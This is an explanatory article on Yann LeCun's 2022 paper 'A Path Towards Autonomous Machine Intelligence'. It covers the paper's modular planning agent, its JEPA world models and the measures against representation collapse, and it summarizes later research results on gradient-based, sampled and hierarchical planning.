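# Yann LeCun's 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence"

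## The proposed agent and how it plans by minimizing predicted cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a 62-page position paper by Yann LeCun. It describes an artificial agent that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and would choose its actions by predicting their consequences. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then chief AI scientist at Meta and also worked at New York University. He posted the paper, marked version 0.9.2 and dated 27 June 2022, on OpenReview, a website where researchers comment on one another's papers.

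The paper reports no experiments, and LeCun warns at the start that it is not a technical or scholarly paper in the usual sense. In a September 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called it a working document that he meant to revise after receiving comments. Meta published a preview, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), four months before the paper.

LeCun observes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials to discover that taking a turn too fast is dangerous. He attributes the difference to people's model of the world, which lets them foresee a skid without experiencing one. This leads him to three questions for AI research. How can machines learn to represent the world, predict and act, largely by observation? How can they reason and plan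 in ways that fit with gradient-based learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI? And how can they represent what they perceive and intend at several levels of detail and over several time scales?

LeCun lists four main contributions. One is the overall design of the agent. Another is JEPA, a type of world model that predicts summaries of the future rather than the future in full detail, along with a layered version called H-JEPA. The other two are a way to train such models and a way to plan with H-JEPA when the outcome is uncertain. LeCun says that almost all the ideas have appeared elsewhere and that he is offering a way to put them together.

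### The modules of the agent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the outputs improve. The gradient guides each change by listing how fast the result would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. To lower the result, training repeatedly moves each parameter a small step against its gradient.

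A camera image can contain millions of pixel values, most of them useless for deciding what to do next. An encoder network turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. Given a representation of the current state of the world and an action, the world model predicts a representation of the next state. To choose between predicted states, the agent scores each one with a single number that LeCun calls the energy, which is low when the agent is doing well and high when it is in trouble.

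LeCun divides the agent into six modules.

| Module | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Signals from the sensors | An estimate of the current state of the world |
| World model | A state and a proposed action, with help from memory where perception leaves gaps | The predicted next state, or several plausible ones |
| Cost | A current or predicted state | The energy of that state, and its gradient |
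| Actor | The current state and the gradient of the predicted cost | Proposed actions to the world model, and the chosen action to the motors |
| Short-term memory | States and their costs | Past states and costs, for the world model and for training part of the cost module |
| Configurator | Input from all the other modules | Settings that prepare perception, world model, cost and actor for the task at hand |

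LeCun gives the agent only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. He guesses that the human brain works in a similar way. Sharing one model lets the agent use knowledge from one task in another, but limits it to thinking through one complex task at a time. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn its job.

All six modules have to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in a module's input alters its output. When a robot moves its arm in the real world, it can see the result, but it can't calculate how a slightly different movement would have turned out. It would have to try many variations, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. With a differentiable world model, the agent can instead run a plan through the model, compute the predicted cost, and trace the gradient backwards from the cost through each predicted state to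 the actions that led there. This is called backpropagation, and it is the same procedure that trains neural networks, except that here it changes the plan and not the network.

### Planning with the world model

LeCun gives the agent two ways of acting, which he names Mode-1 and Mode-2 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and deliberate "System 2". Mode-2 is the one that plans. A Mode-2 episode has seven steps:

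1. Perceive. The perception module encodes the current state, and the cost module computes its energy.
2. Propose. The actor suggests a sequence of actions, which at this stage may be a poor one.
3. Simulate. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and so on: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where s[t] is the state at time t and a[t] the action.
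4. Evaluate. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the total cost of the plan is the sum F = Σ C(s[t]), with t running from 1 to the last predicted step T. The current state does not count, since no action can change it any more.
5. Improve. The actor changes the actions so as to lower F, normally by following the gradient. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. Act. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest of the plan.
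7. Store. The memory keeps the states and their costs for later training.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the state is a position on a line, an action is a movement, and the world model is simply Pred(s, a) = s + a. The agent stands at 0 and wants to be at 2, so its cost is C(s) = (s − 2)². It plans two actions, a and b. The predicted positions are then a and a + b, and the total cost is

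F = (a − 2)² + (a + b − 2)².

The actor starts with both actions at zero, which would leave the agent where it is, at a cost of 4 + 4 = 8. The gradient is −8 for the first action and −4 for the second, because the first movement affects both predicted positions. One step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes the actions to 0.8 and 0.4, and the cost drops to 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08. A second step gives 1.2 and 0.56, at a cost of about 0.70. Further steps approach the best plan, which is to move by 2 and then by 0, at zero cost. The agent makes the first movement, observes its new position, and plans again.

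Planning again after every action helps when predictions are wrong, because the agent can correct its course before the errors accumulate. The extra planning seems wasteful in a world this predictable.

F adds up the cost of every predicted state, whereas many current planners score only the last one. In the example, scoring only the last state would leave the cost (a + b − 2)², which is zero for any two movements that add up to 2, including 0 followed by 2. An agent that chose this plan would carry out the 0, plan again from the same spot, and could stand still forever. Gradient search starting from two zeros would do somewhat better. It would split the distance equally between the two movements, so the agent would reach 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never quite reach 2. Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found this kind of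 problem in practice. When a planner carries out only the start of its plan, scoring only the final state can make a sound world model look bad. Adding up costs along the way fixed much of the problem on standard tasks.

Little of this procedure is new. Engineers know it as model-predictive control, in which a controller plans a sequence of actions with a model, carries out the beginning, and plans again. LeCun dates the use of predictive models in control to the 1950s and told ZDNET that he was "not claiming any novelty" for planning by minimizing a cost. In classical optimal control, however, engineers write down the model and the cost from the physics of the machine, whereas LeCun wants the agent to learn the model and part of the cost. Learning the model is not new either, and he cites work from the early 1990s that used neural networks to do it.

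In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards that come from the environment, so it has to act to find out what the reward is. LeCun's agent, by contrast, knows its own cost function and can differentiate it, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal. It can therefore work out the cost of an action without taking it.

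### When following the gradient fails

In the position example, the cost is shaped like a smooth bowl, so every step against the gradient leads towards the bottom. LeCun expected real problems to be harder. A driver choosing between left and right at a fork has no halfway option, and a gradient is of little use where a tiny change in the action flips the outcome. He thought this would happen mostly at high levels of abstraction, where the agent decides what to do rather than how far to turn the wheel. For such cases he suggests older methods that need no gradient, such as dynamic programming, which builds the best long plan from the best short ones, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves. The paper does not settle on a method, and LeCun concedes that the optimization "may be very difficult in practice".

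Gradient-based planning ran into a problem that LeCun had not stressed. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, compared the cost that a world model predicted for a plan with the plan's actual cost in a simulator. As the gradient search went on, the predicted cost fell but the actual cost did not. The search was exploiting flaws in the model by finding action sequences that the model wrongly predicted would work well.

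Most researchers therefore plan by sampling, usually with the cross-entropy method. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the few with the lowest cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution centered on those. After 30 rounds, it takes the average as its plan. This uses no gradient, but it requires simulating 9,000 sequences per plan and becomes harder to apply as the number of action variables grows. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

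Agrawal and colleagues instead tried to make gradient-based planning work. They suspected that the search might be reaching situations the model had never seen in training, or that the cost might vary so unevenly with the actions that the search got stuck on poor plans. To test the first idea, they retrained the model on the plans the search produced, corrected with the simulator. This made no difference on two of three tasks. To test the second, they trained the model on inputs altered slightly in the most damaging direction, which smooths its response. Before this training, gradient planning succeeded in 68% of attempts in a simulated maze and the cross-entropy method in 92%. Afterward, gradient planning reached 98%. Across six simulated tasks, it matched, beat or came within a percentage point of the cross-entropy method, in about a tenth of the time. They did not test it on a physical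 robot. On this evidence, LeCun's original choice of search looks viable again, provided that the world model is trained with the later search in mind.

Sampling also has weaknesses. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how many failures come from the search rather than the world model. Two of their three world models take actions in blocks of five, and the standard planner draws each of the five independently at random. These actions mostly cancel out, so the sampled plans seldom move far in any direction. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it for all five steps, using the same models and the same amount of computation. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so the search caused at least 55% of the original failures (38% at the low end of their estimate).

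LeCun wrote that world models are arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the next decades. On these small benchmarks, where two of the three models already succeeded in about nine of ten attempts, the search was at least as big an obstacle as the world model.

### Acting without planning

Mode-2 is demanding because it ties up the agent's only world model. In Mode-1, the agent skips planning, and a policy network in the actor computes an action directly from the current state, a = A(s). The agent can have many such networks for different tasks and run several at once. While acting in Mode-1, it can still learn about the world by predicting the next state and comparing the prediction with what it observes.

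The policy network learns from Mode-2. After the agent plans a good sequence of actions, training adjusts the network so that its output in each state comes closer to the action the planner chose there. In the position example, the planner picks 2 when the agent is at 0, and 0 when it is at 2. A network that learned the rule A(s) = 2 − s would reproduce both choices without any search. LeCun says the agent acquires a new skill through planning and then "compiles" it into a network that reacts without planning. The network is less flexible than the planner. If the target moves from 2 to 3, Mode-2 needs only a new cost function, but the policy keeps steering to 2 until the configurator adjusts it or the agent retrains it.

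A policy network can also give Mode-2 an initial plan to improve. The policy proposes a whole sequence of actions, with the world model predicting each next state, and the agent searches from there. Recent work suggests that this use matters more than LeCun's brief mention of it implies. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a world model that steers a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. The researchers ran plans from identical starting points and measured how far from its target each one actually ended. Ten steps of gradient search reduced this error from 25.3 to 23.0. After eighty more steps it was 23.4, although the model predicted steady improvement throughout.

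They then trained a separate network to propose plans, using recorded movements and where those movements had led. The world model chose among 100 proposals without any gradient steps, and the error fell to 20.2. The model was better at ranking these proposals than plans from the long gradient search, which had been optimized to score well under the model. It picked the best of eight learned proposals 22% of the time, against 12.5% for chance, but did no better than chance with eight plans from the search.

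LeCun proposes training the Mode-1 policy to imitate Mode-2 plans, so it will also learn any plans that exploit flaws in the world model. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from what actually happened.

### What the agent tries to minimize

Everything the agent does follows from its cost module, which has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures how badly off the agent is right now. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts how badly off it is going to be. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

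IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

For a robot, one term of the intrinsic cost might be high when the battery runs low, and another when a joint is under too much force. LeCun also suggests terms that reward standing upright, curiosity, and the company of people. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can prioritize different things at different times. LeCun prefers specifying objectives to programming behavior directly, because an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it when changed conditions would break a fixed routine. He also expects such agents to have something equivalent to emotions, with pain or pleasure coming from the intrinsic cost and fear or elation from the critic's predictions.

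The agent must not be able to learn or alter its intrinsic cost. LeCun says this is to prevent "behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behavior. In the position example, if training could change C as well as the actions, the easiest way to lower the cost would be to make C zero everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to move. The configurator can still change the weights of the cost terms, though not the terms themselves, and LeCun worries that too much freedom to do so would make the agent's basic drives hard to control. There is a separate dispute about whether a fixed cost would make the agent safe.

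The critic, by contrast, has to learn. It lets the agent take account of consequences beyond the end of its plan without running the world model any further. Meta AI's preview in February 2022 still listed the training of the critic among the things to be worked out, and by June LeCun had a simple scheme. The memory stores triplets: a time τ, the state s at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from a later moment, τ + δ. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between the critic's output for the old state and the cost that followed:

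‖IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ)‖²

Suppose the cost in the position example is entirely intrinsic. The agent is at position 0 at time 0, with a cost of 4, and at position 2 at time 1, with a cost of 0. With δ = 1, the critic learns to predict 0 for position 0, because the cost one step later was 0. If the agent had stayed put, the critic would have learned to predict 4. Its predictions therefore depend on how the agent tends to behave, and they go out of date when that behavior changes. The stored states may also be imagined ones from a planning episode, in which case the world model's errors carry over into the critic's predictions.

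LeCun notes that reinforcement learning already trains critics in much this way, and researchers have since combined reinforcement learning with his approach. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder with a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of a state, which is similar to the critic's forecast. In two simple simulated environments, one with a wall and one with a maze, planning with the resulting representations reached the goal more often than planning with representations learned through prediction alone.

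## Training a world model that predicts representations instead of pixels

A world model can learn from video by predicting how each clip continues, but the same clip could have many plausible continuations. A car approaching a fork may go left or right, and the leaves beside the road may move in countless ways. A network that has to make a single prediction does best by averaging the possibilities, and Dawid and LeCun point out that for images this produces a blur. Language models avoid this problem by giving a probability to every word in a dictionary, but there is no such dictionary of possible video frames.

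### Scoring futures instead of producing them

LeCun's model has to judge whether a proposed continuation of a clip is plausible, but it doesn't have to produce one. Let x be the part of the clip that the model has seen and y a proposed continuation. The model, called an energy-based model, computes an energy F(x, y), which is low if y could plausibly follow x and high if it could not. This energy measures how badly x and y fit together, unlike the energy in the cost module, which measures how badly off the agent is. Any number of continuations can have low energy, and the energies don't have to add up to 1 as probabilities do.

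To judge whether y fits x, the model may need information that x does not contain. Suppose x shows a car before a fork and y shows it on the left branch. The two fit together if the driver turned left. LeCun represents this missing information with a latent variable z, which the model has to infer. It looks for the value of z that makes the pair fit best, and takes the energy at that value:

F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

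At the fork, z could be 0 for left and 1 for right. If y shows the car on the left branch, z = 0 gives the lower energy. If y shows the car among the trees, the energy is high for both values of z. Inferring z this way requires y, which is available in training. A planning agent has not seen the future yet, so it must consider several values of z.

In a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the comparison takes place between representations. One encoder turns x into s_x, another turns y into s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x and z. The energy is the prediction error:

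E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures distance, for example as a squared difference. In an agent's world model, the predictor also receives the action.

A JEPA can allow for several futures in two ways. Its encoder can ignore a detail, such as how leaves move, so that the representation s_y and the energy are the same for every movement. For differences that the representation keeps, such as which branch of a road the car took, the predictor can vary the latent variable z to produce different predictions.

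Suppose s_y is a single number, 0 if the car went left and 4 if it went right, and D is the squared difference. The table shows the energy of five possible values of s_y under three predictors. One outputs 0 or 4 depending on z. Another has no z and predicts the average, 2, because both turns are equally common. The third ignores s_x and outputs z, which can take any value.

| s_y | Energy if z selects 0 or 4 | Energy without z | Energy if the predictor copies z |
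|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Only the predictor that chooses between 0 and 4 gets this right. Without z, the predictor blurs the two turns together, and the model gives its lowest energy to a car halfway between the branches. The encoder could avoid this by giving both turns the same s_y, but then the agent could not tell them apart. The predictor that copies z can match any future perfectly, so it cannot distinguish possible futures from impossible ones.

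### Preventing collapse

LeCun says a model has collapsed when its energy is low for every pair. This can happen by copying z, but an easier way is for both encoders to output the same constant for every input, which makes prediction trivial. A network that predicts pixels without a latent variable can't collapse, because the video fixes its target, but a JEPA learns its own target, so training can make that target arbitrarily easy to predict.

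LeCun considers two remedies. The first, contrastive training, shows the model real pairs and mismatched ones, such as the start of one clip with the end of another. It lowers the energy of the real pairs and raises that of the mismatched ones. But the energy rises only where there is a mismatched example, and LeCun warns that in the worst case the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Placing examples at ten values along each dimension, for instance, takes 100 of them in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. A representation has fewer dimensions than a video, but in his view still too many.

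He prefers regularized training, which lowers the energy of real pairs while limiting how much of the space can have low energy at all. If z has only two possible values, for instance, at most two values of s_y can have zero energy. For a JEPA, LeCun sets four criteria:

1. s_x should carry as much information as possible about x. Otherwise its encoder could output a constant.
2. s_y should carry as much information as possible about y, for the same reason.
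3. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x. Otherwise the encoders could keep every leaf and ripple, whether or not the present gives any clue to them.
4. z should carry as little information as possible. Otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from it.

To meet the last one, the designer can give z only a few possible values or dimensions, force most of its entries to zero, or add noise to it. The information in a representation is harder to control, because nobody can measure it directly without making assumptions. LeCun suggests VICReg, a method he had developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce. It passes each representation through a small network that expands it into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding, and then combines three terms:

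- The variance term adds a penalty when a component of the embedding varies too little across a batch of examples.
- The covariance term adds a penalty when two components rise and fall together, so that they have to carry different information.
- The prediction term is the error D.

If the encoders collapse and give all four clips in a batch the embedding (5, 5), the prediction error is zero, but so is the standard deviation of each component. If the variance term requires a standard deviation of at least 1, each component incurs the full penalty of 1. If the embeddings are instead (−1, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 1), each component has a standard deviation of about 1.15, which is enough, but the second component repeats the first. Their covariance is 1.33, which the covariance term penalizes. With (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the standard deviations are the same and the covariance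 is zero, so neither term adds a penalty.

These terms keep the embedding varied but don't ensure that it is useful. As Fu, Siebert and colleagues note in *LeWAM* (2026), Sobal, LeCun and colleagues reported in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) that JEPAs can favor distractions that persist over time. A fixed background is perfectly predictable within a clip and differs between clips, so an encoder can satisfy VICReg by encoding the background and ignoring whatever moves in front of it. LeCun had foreseen that a JEPA might need to be pushed towards relevant information, and he proposed training extra outputs to predict quantities known to matter for the task.

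### From images to a robot arm

The best-known early JEPAs, Meta's I-JEPA for images (2023) and V-JEPA for video (2024), hide patches of the input and predict their representations from the rest. According to *LeWorldModel*, they typically prevent collapse by producing the targets with a slowly moving average of the encoder in training, and by not sending gradients through that averaged encoder. The targets therefore cannot move directly towards whatever is easiest to predict. This works well in practice, but a constant output would still have zero error, and in general the procedure does not minimize any well-defined objective. These models do not use LeCun's recipe, VICReg, which puts the protection against collapse into the objective itself.

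In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) kept both tricks and scaled up the method. They trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, without information about actions. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. This is close to LeCun's idea of learning mostly by observation, with little interaction.

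The researchers tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They gave it a picture of the goal, and the planner searched for actions that would bring the predicted representation close to that of the picture, planning again after each action. In three tests of reaching for a point, the arm came within 4 cm of the target. The system could also grasp objects and put them down elsewhere, and it had the highest success rate of the three systems compared, though with only ten trials per task. For moving an object, people also supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, so the planner did not have to divide the task into stages.

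### Replacing the tricks with one regularizer

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call existing JEPA training "brittle" and compare designing protections against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Their proposed regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. Because checking this in hundreds of dimensions at once would be hard, SIGReg projects each batch of representations onto random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a one-dimensional bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, a theorem guarantees that the whole distribution is the intended Gaussian.

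This rules out constant representations, as VICReg's variance term does, because a constant does not follow a bell curve. It also goes further than VICReg's covariance term, because the components of such a Gaussian are fully independent, whereas zero covariance rules out only linear relationships. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for a fixed total variance, this distribution minimizes the expected error of certain simple predictors that later use the representation. The method has one weight to tune. It worked on more than 60 network designs, and a large encoder trained with it reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top.

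*LeWorldModel* applies SIGReg to planning. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers, and its predictor uses these and an action to compute the 192 numbers for the next image. The training objective is the squared prediction error plus SIGReg. The objective for PLDM, an earlier model that extends VICReg to sequences, has seven terms and six weights to balance them. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It beat PLDM and DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, at pushing a T-shaped block and moving a two-joint arm to a target, and it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

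The researchers also tested whether the model had learned some physics. When they made an object jump to a random place in the middle of a clip, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments. Changing an object's color raised the error less, and that increase was not statistically significant.

However, LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals in the simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms. A likely reason is that the regularizer pushes the representations to spread over a 192-dimensional Gaussian, which is difficult when two coordinates describe the dot completely.

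None of these systems infers the latent variable z. In V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, the planner minimizes over actions, and the predictor makes one prediction for each action. V-JEPA 2 receives markers for the hidden patches during its first stage of training, but these only show where the patches are. LeJEPA has no predictor. All three therefore rely on the encoder to drop whatever is unpredictable, and none can keep left and right as separate possibilities. This matters less for a robot arm at a table where little else moves, because the next state depends mostly on the arm's own movement. LeCun introduced latent variables to handle situations like traffic, and suggested that an agent's model of its own body might do without them.

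### How reliable are the learned models?

Fu and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on ten simulated tasks, six of them harder than those in its original evaluation, and it succeeded in 50.9% of attempts on average. It succeeded in 2.8% of attempts on a task called Transport, and averaged 10.9% on four tasks with goals 100 steps away. LeWAM, their own JEPA, also uses SIGReg but learns to propose actions while learning to predict. It succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on the ten tasks and 46.2% on the four tasks with distant goals.

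Some of this gap must come from better planning, since LeWAM starts its search from learned proposals and LeWorldModel from random actions. But the position of the robot's body and the actions it had taken were also easier to recover from LeWAM's representations than from LeWorldModel's. Learning to act seems to have made LeWAM's encoder keep information that is lost when training only on prediction.

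Low prediction error doesn't rule out this kind of loss. A JEPA predicts its own representation, so its error can fall because it models the world better or because it represents less of it. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of LeWorldModel.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers a case where a few hidden quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what the camera sees, possibly in a complicated way. It shows that if these quantities are independent and Gaussian and change from frame to frame by a simple random process, the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers all of them, up to a rotation or reflection. A rotation does not harm planning as long as the function the planner minimizes does not depend on direction.

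The proof depends on how well different features persist from one frame to the next. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, an encoder that outputs the quantity itself also has a correlation of 0.9, while a purely quadratic feature of it has only 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. LeJEPA trains the encoder to produce outputs that agree between frames, so any distortion increases the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution.

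Encoders may learn worse representations from real data. The researchers trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear function of the angles accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation. When they used recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%. An agent that heads straight for its goals visits a narrow and uneven set of states. Something closer to random exploration appears to be better for training a world model.

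Results in the same paper are consistent with LeCun's argument against contrastive training. On artificial data with 2,048 hidden quantities, VICReg and SIGReg both recovered more than 99.9% of the variation, while InfoNCE, a popular contrastive method, recovered about 73%. Klindt and colleagues attribute the gap to an InfoNCE setting that they kept fixed as the dimension grew, so better tuning might narrow it.

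### Should a world model predict pixels after all?

A generative world model predicts observations, such as the next frames of a video. LeCun argues that this wastes effort on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond. The model can represent them with a latent variable but cannot leave them out of its predictions.

The robot experiments with V-JEPA 2 support LeCun's view that predicting representations takes less computation than predicting pixels. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of the reaching trials but did less well at handling objects.

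In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue against LeCun's approach. Some of the same researchers then built a generative world model, *PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), and answered LeCun directly. PAN predicts a representation of the next state and decodes it into video. It is trained by comparing that video with what really happened.

Their theoretical argument is that a model which reconstructs observations well must also predict representations well, while the reverse does not hold. LeCun could accept this, since a JEPA is supposed to discard some of its input. The disagreement is over whether it discards the right things, and the critics have some evidence that it doesn't. A small network could recover the position of a robot arm's gripper almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's representation of the scene (a correlation of 0.998), but it could hardly recover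 the gripper's rotation (0.21), which can matter a great deal for picking something up. However, the same test on DINO-WM, which doesn't predict pixels either, gave 0.92 for rotation. The loss therefore seems to come from LeWorldModel's small encoder or its training, and not from predicting representations as such.

The team also argues that the computation needed to generate video is manageable. PAN's decoder receives only a partly blurred version of the preceding segment, which encourages it to rely on lasting structure rather than incidental detail. However, one stage of training used 960 high-end graphics processors.

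Finally, they object that preventing collapse in a JEPA takes extra loss terms and delicate tuning, which are easy to overlook. This was a fair description of PLDM, but it applies much less to LeJEPA, which has only one loss weight to tune.

PAN shows that generated video can help with planning. When a vision-language model used PAN to compare possible actions, its task success was 26.7% and 23.4% higher in two sets of tests than when it worked alone. Other world models helped on some tasks and hurt performance on others, which the team takes as a sign that realistic video can still get cause and effect wrong. PAN also drifts from reality over long simulations. It does not test the claim that reconstruction forces an encoder to keep what matters, because its encoder was pretrained and kept frozen.

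Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They derived a bound linking a JEPA's training error to the quality of the plans made with it, and found that predicting representations worked better than predicting the inputs themselves when observations were unpredictable and when the planning task was difficult. LeCun designed JEPA for these conditions.

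## Planning over long periods with a hierarchy of world models

LeCun argues that an agent needs world models at several levels of detail. A prediction can reach further ahead if it leaves out details that can't be predicted that far in advance. In his example, a driver can predict the car's path quite accurately over the next few seconds, but not over a whole trip, because that path depends on traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers. The driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive and which roads it will take.

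A detailed model's errors also build up, because it feeds each prediction into the next. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests this on recordings of real robot arms, comparing a model trained to predict in short steps with one trained to cover a longer stretch in a single step. The short-step model was more accurate up to about 1 second ahead. The long-step model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds, because the short-step model had to chain as many as 16 predictions to look 2 seconds ahead. Both models predicted the same kind of representation, so the long-step model's advantage came from taking fewer steps, not from leaving out detail.

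### Stacking JEPAs

LeCun designed the hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA, to provide both advantages. In the two-level version, JEPA-1 encodes the observations and predicts a short way ahead. JEPA-2 encodes JEPA-1's representation into a more abstract one and predicts further ahead. JEPA training favors representations that are easy to predict, so a level that predicts further ahead should drop details that can be predicted only a short way ahead. JEPA-1 might represent the car's exact position and speed, and JEPA-2 its rough position on a map. A latent variable at the higher level could represent the choice between routes. LeCun allows for more levels, and for training them one at a time or all together.

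LeCun wants actions to form a hierarchy too. Commuting to work might consist of driving to the station and catching a train. Driving to the station involves leaving the house and starting the car, and so on down to individual muscle movements. The commuter cannot plan these movements in advance, because they depend on obstacles not yet seen. LeCun notes that most existing methods of hierarchical planning need people to define the intermediate actions, whereas he wants the agent to learn them.

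### Planning from the top down

LeCun illustrates the procedure with two levels and four time steps, where one high-level step spans two low-level ones:

1. Encode the observation x at both levels: s[0] = Enc1(x) and s2[0] = Enc2(s[0]).
2. Search for two abstract actions, a2[2] and a2[4], that minimize the cost of the final high-level state, C(s2[4]).
3. Turn each abstract action into a condition on the low-level state. The action a2[2] is not a movement. It describes what has to be true at step 2 for the high-level prediction to hold, and a cost C(s[2]) measures how far the low-level state is from meeting it. C(s[4]) does the same for a2[4].
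4. Search for four real actions, a[0] to a[3], that minimize these two costs.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example starts at position 0 and its goal is to be at 8 after four steps. The top level might set targets of 4 after two steps and 8 after four. The low-level costs are then (s[2] − 4)² and (s[4] − 8)², and four movements of 2 bring both to zero.

LeCun calls this top-down order greedy because the top level chooses a plan before the lower level has looked for a way to carry it out. A driver's high-level plan might include a shortcut that turns out to be impossible to enter from the current lane. If both levels searched together, the top level could take this into account and choose another road. LeCun says this joint optimization would be better, but he does not work out a procedure for it.

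### Planning when the future is uncertain

A situation can have several possible outcomes even when they are described coarsely, so LeCun gives the predictor at each level a latent variable z. During planning, the agent samples z with probability proportional to e^(−R(z)), where R(z) is the regularizer, a penalty that limits how much information z can carry. If z can only be a left turn, with R = 0, or a right turn, with R = 1, the agent samples left about 73% of the time.

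Each set of sampled values produces one possible future. The agent repeats the process with different samples and looks for the actions with the lowest average cost. It can also add a penalty for variance. If a motorway takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability and a back road always takes 30, the averages are the same, but the penalty leads the agent to choose the back road.

If z has k possible values at each step, there are k^t futures over t steps, or 1,048,576 over 20 steps when k = 2. LeCun suggests exploring only the promising futures, as game-playing programs do.

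The hierarchy could also reduce the number of futures to consider, although LeCun does not calculate by how much. If the top level sets a subgoal for step 10, the lower level has to consider only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 futures before then, and it can plan the remaining steps once it gets there. This assumes that the agent can get close to the subgoal however the first ten steps turn out, and that the subgoal includes everything about those steps that affects later ones. For example, if a subgoal specifies a car's location but not how much fuel it should have left, the car could run out later. The top level must also find a good subgoal, which means considering the uncertainty in its own, coarser predictions.

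### Remembering the world and choosing subgoals

Over a long task, the agent also has to keep track of things it can't currently see. Neural networks usually pass on the whole state of the world as one long list of numbers, which is wasteful when little has changed. Carrying a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room affects the bottle and the two rooms, and nothing else. LeCun therefore proposes a writable memory with an entry for each object or place. After an event, the world model sends out a new value r, along with a query that determines which entries to change. An entry with the old value v becomes

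c·r + (1 − c)·v

where c measures how well the entry matches the query. An entry with c = 0 stays as it was, and one with c = 1 takes the new value.

Roynard (2026) considers this insufficient for an agent that has to accumulate facts, in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*. In LeCun's design, facts are stored either in the weights of the world model, which change only through training, or in a temporary memory. The agent has no lasting record of where a fact came from or which earlier claim it replaced. Roynard acknowledges that LeCun was proposing a way to learn, not a storage system for deployed agents.

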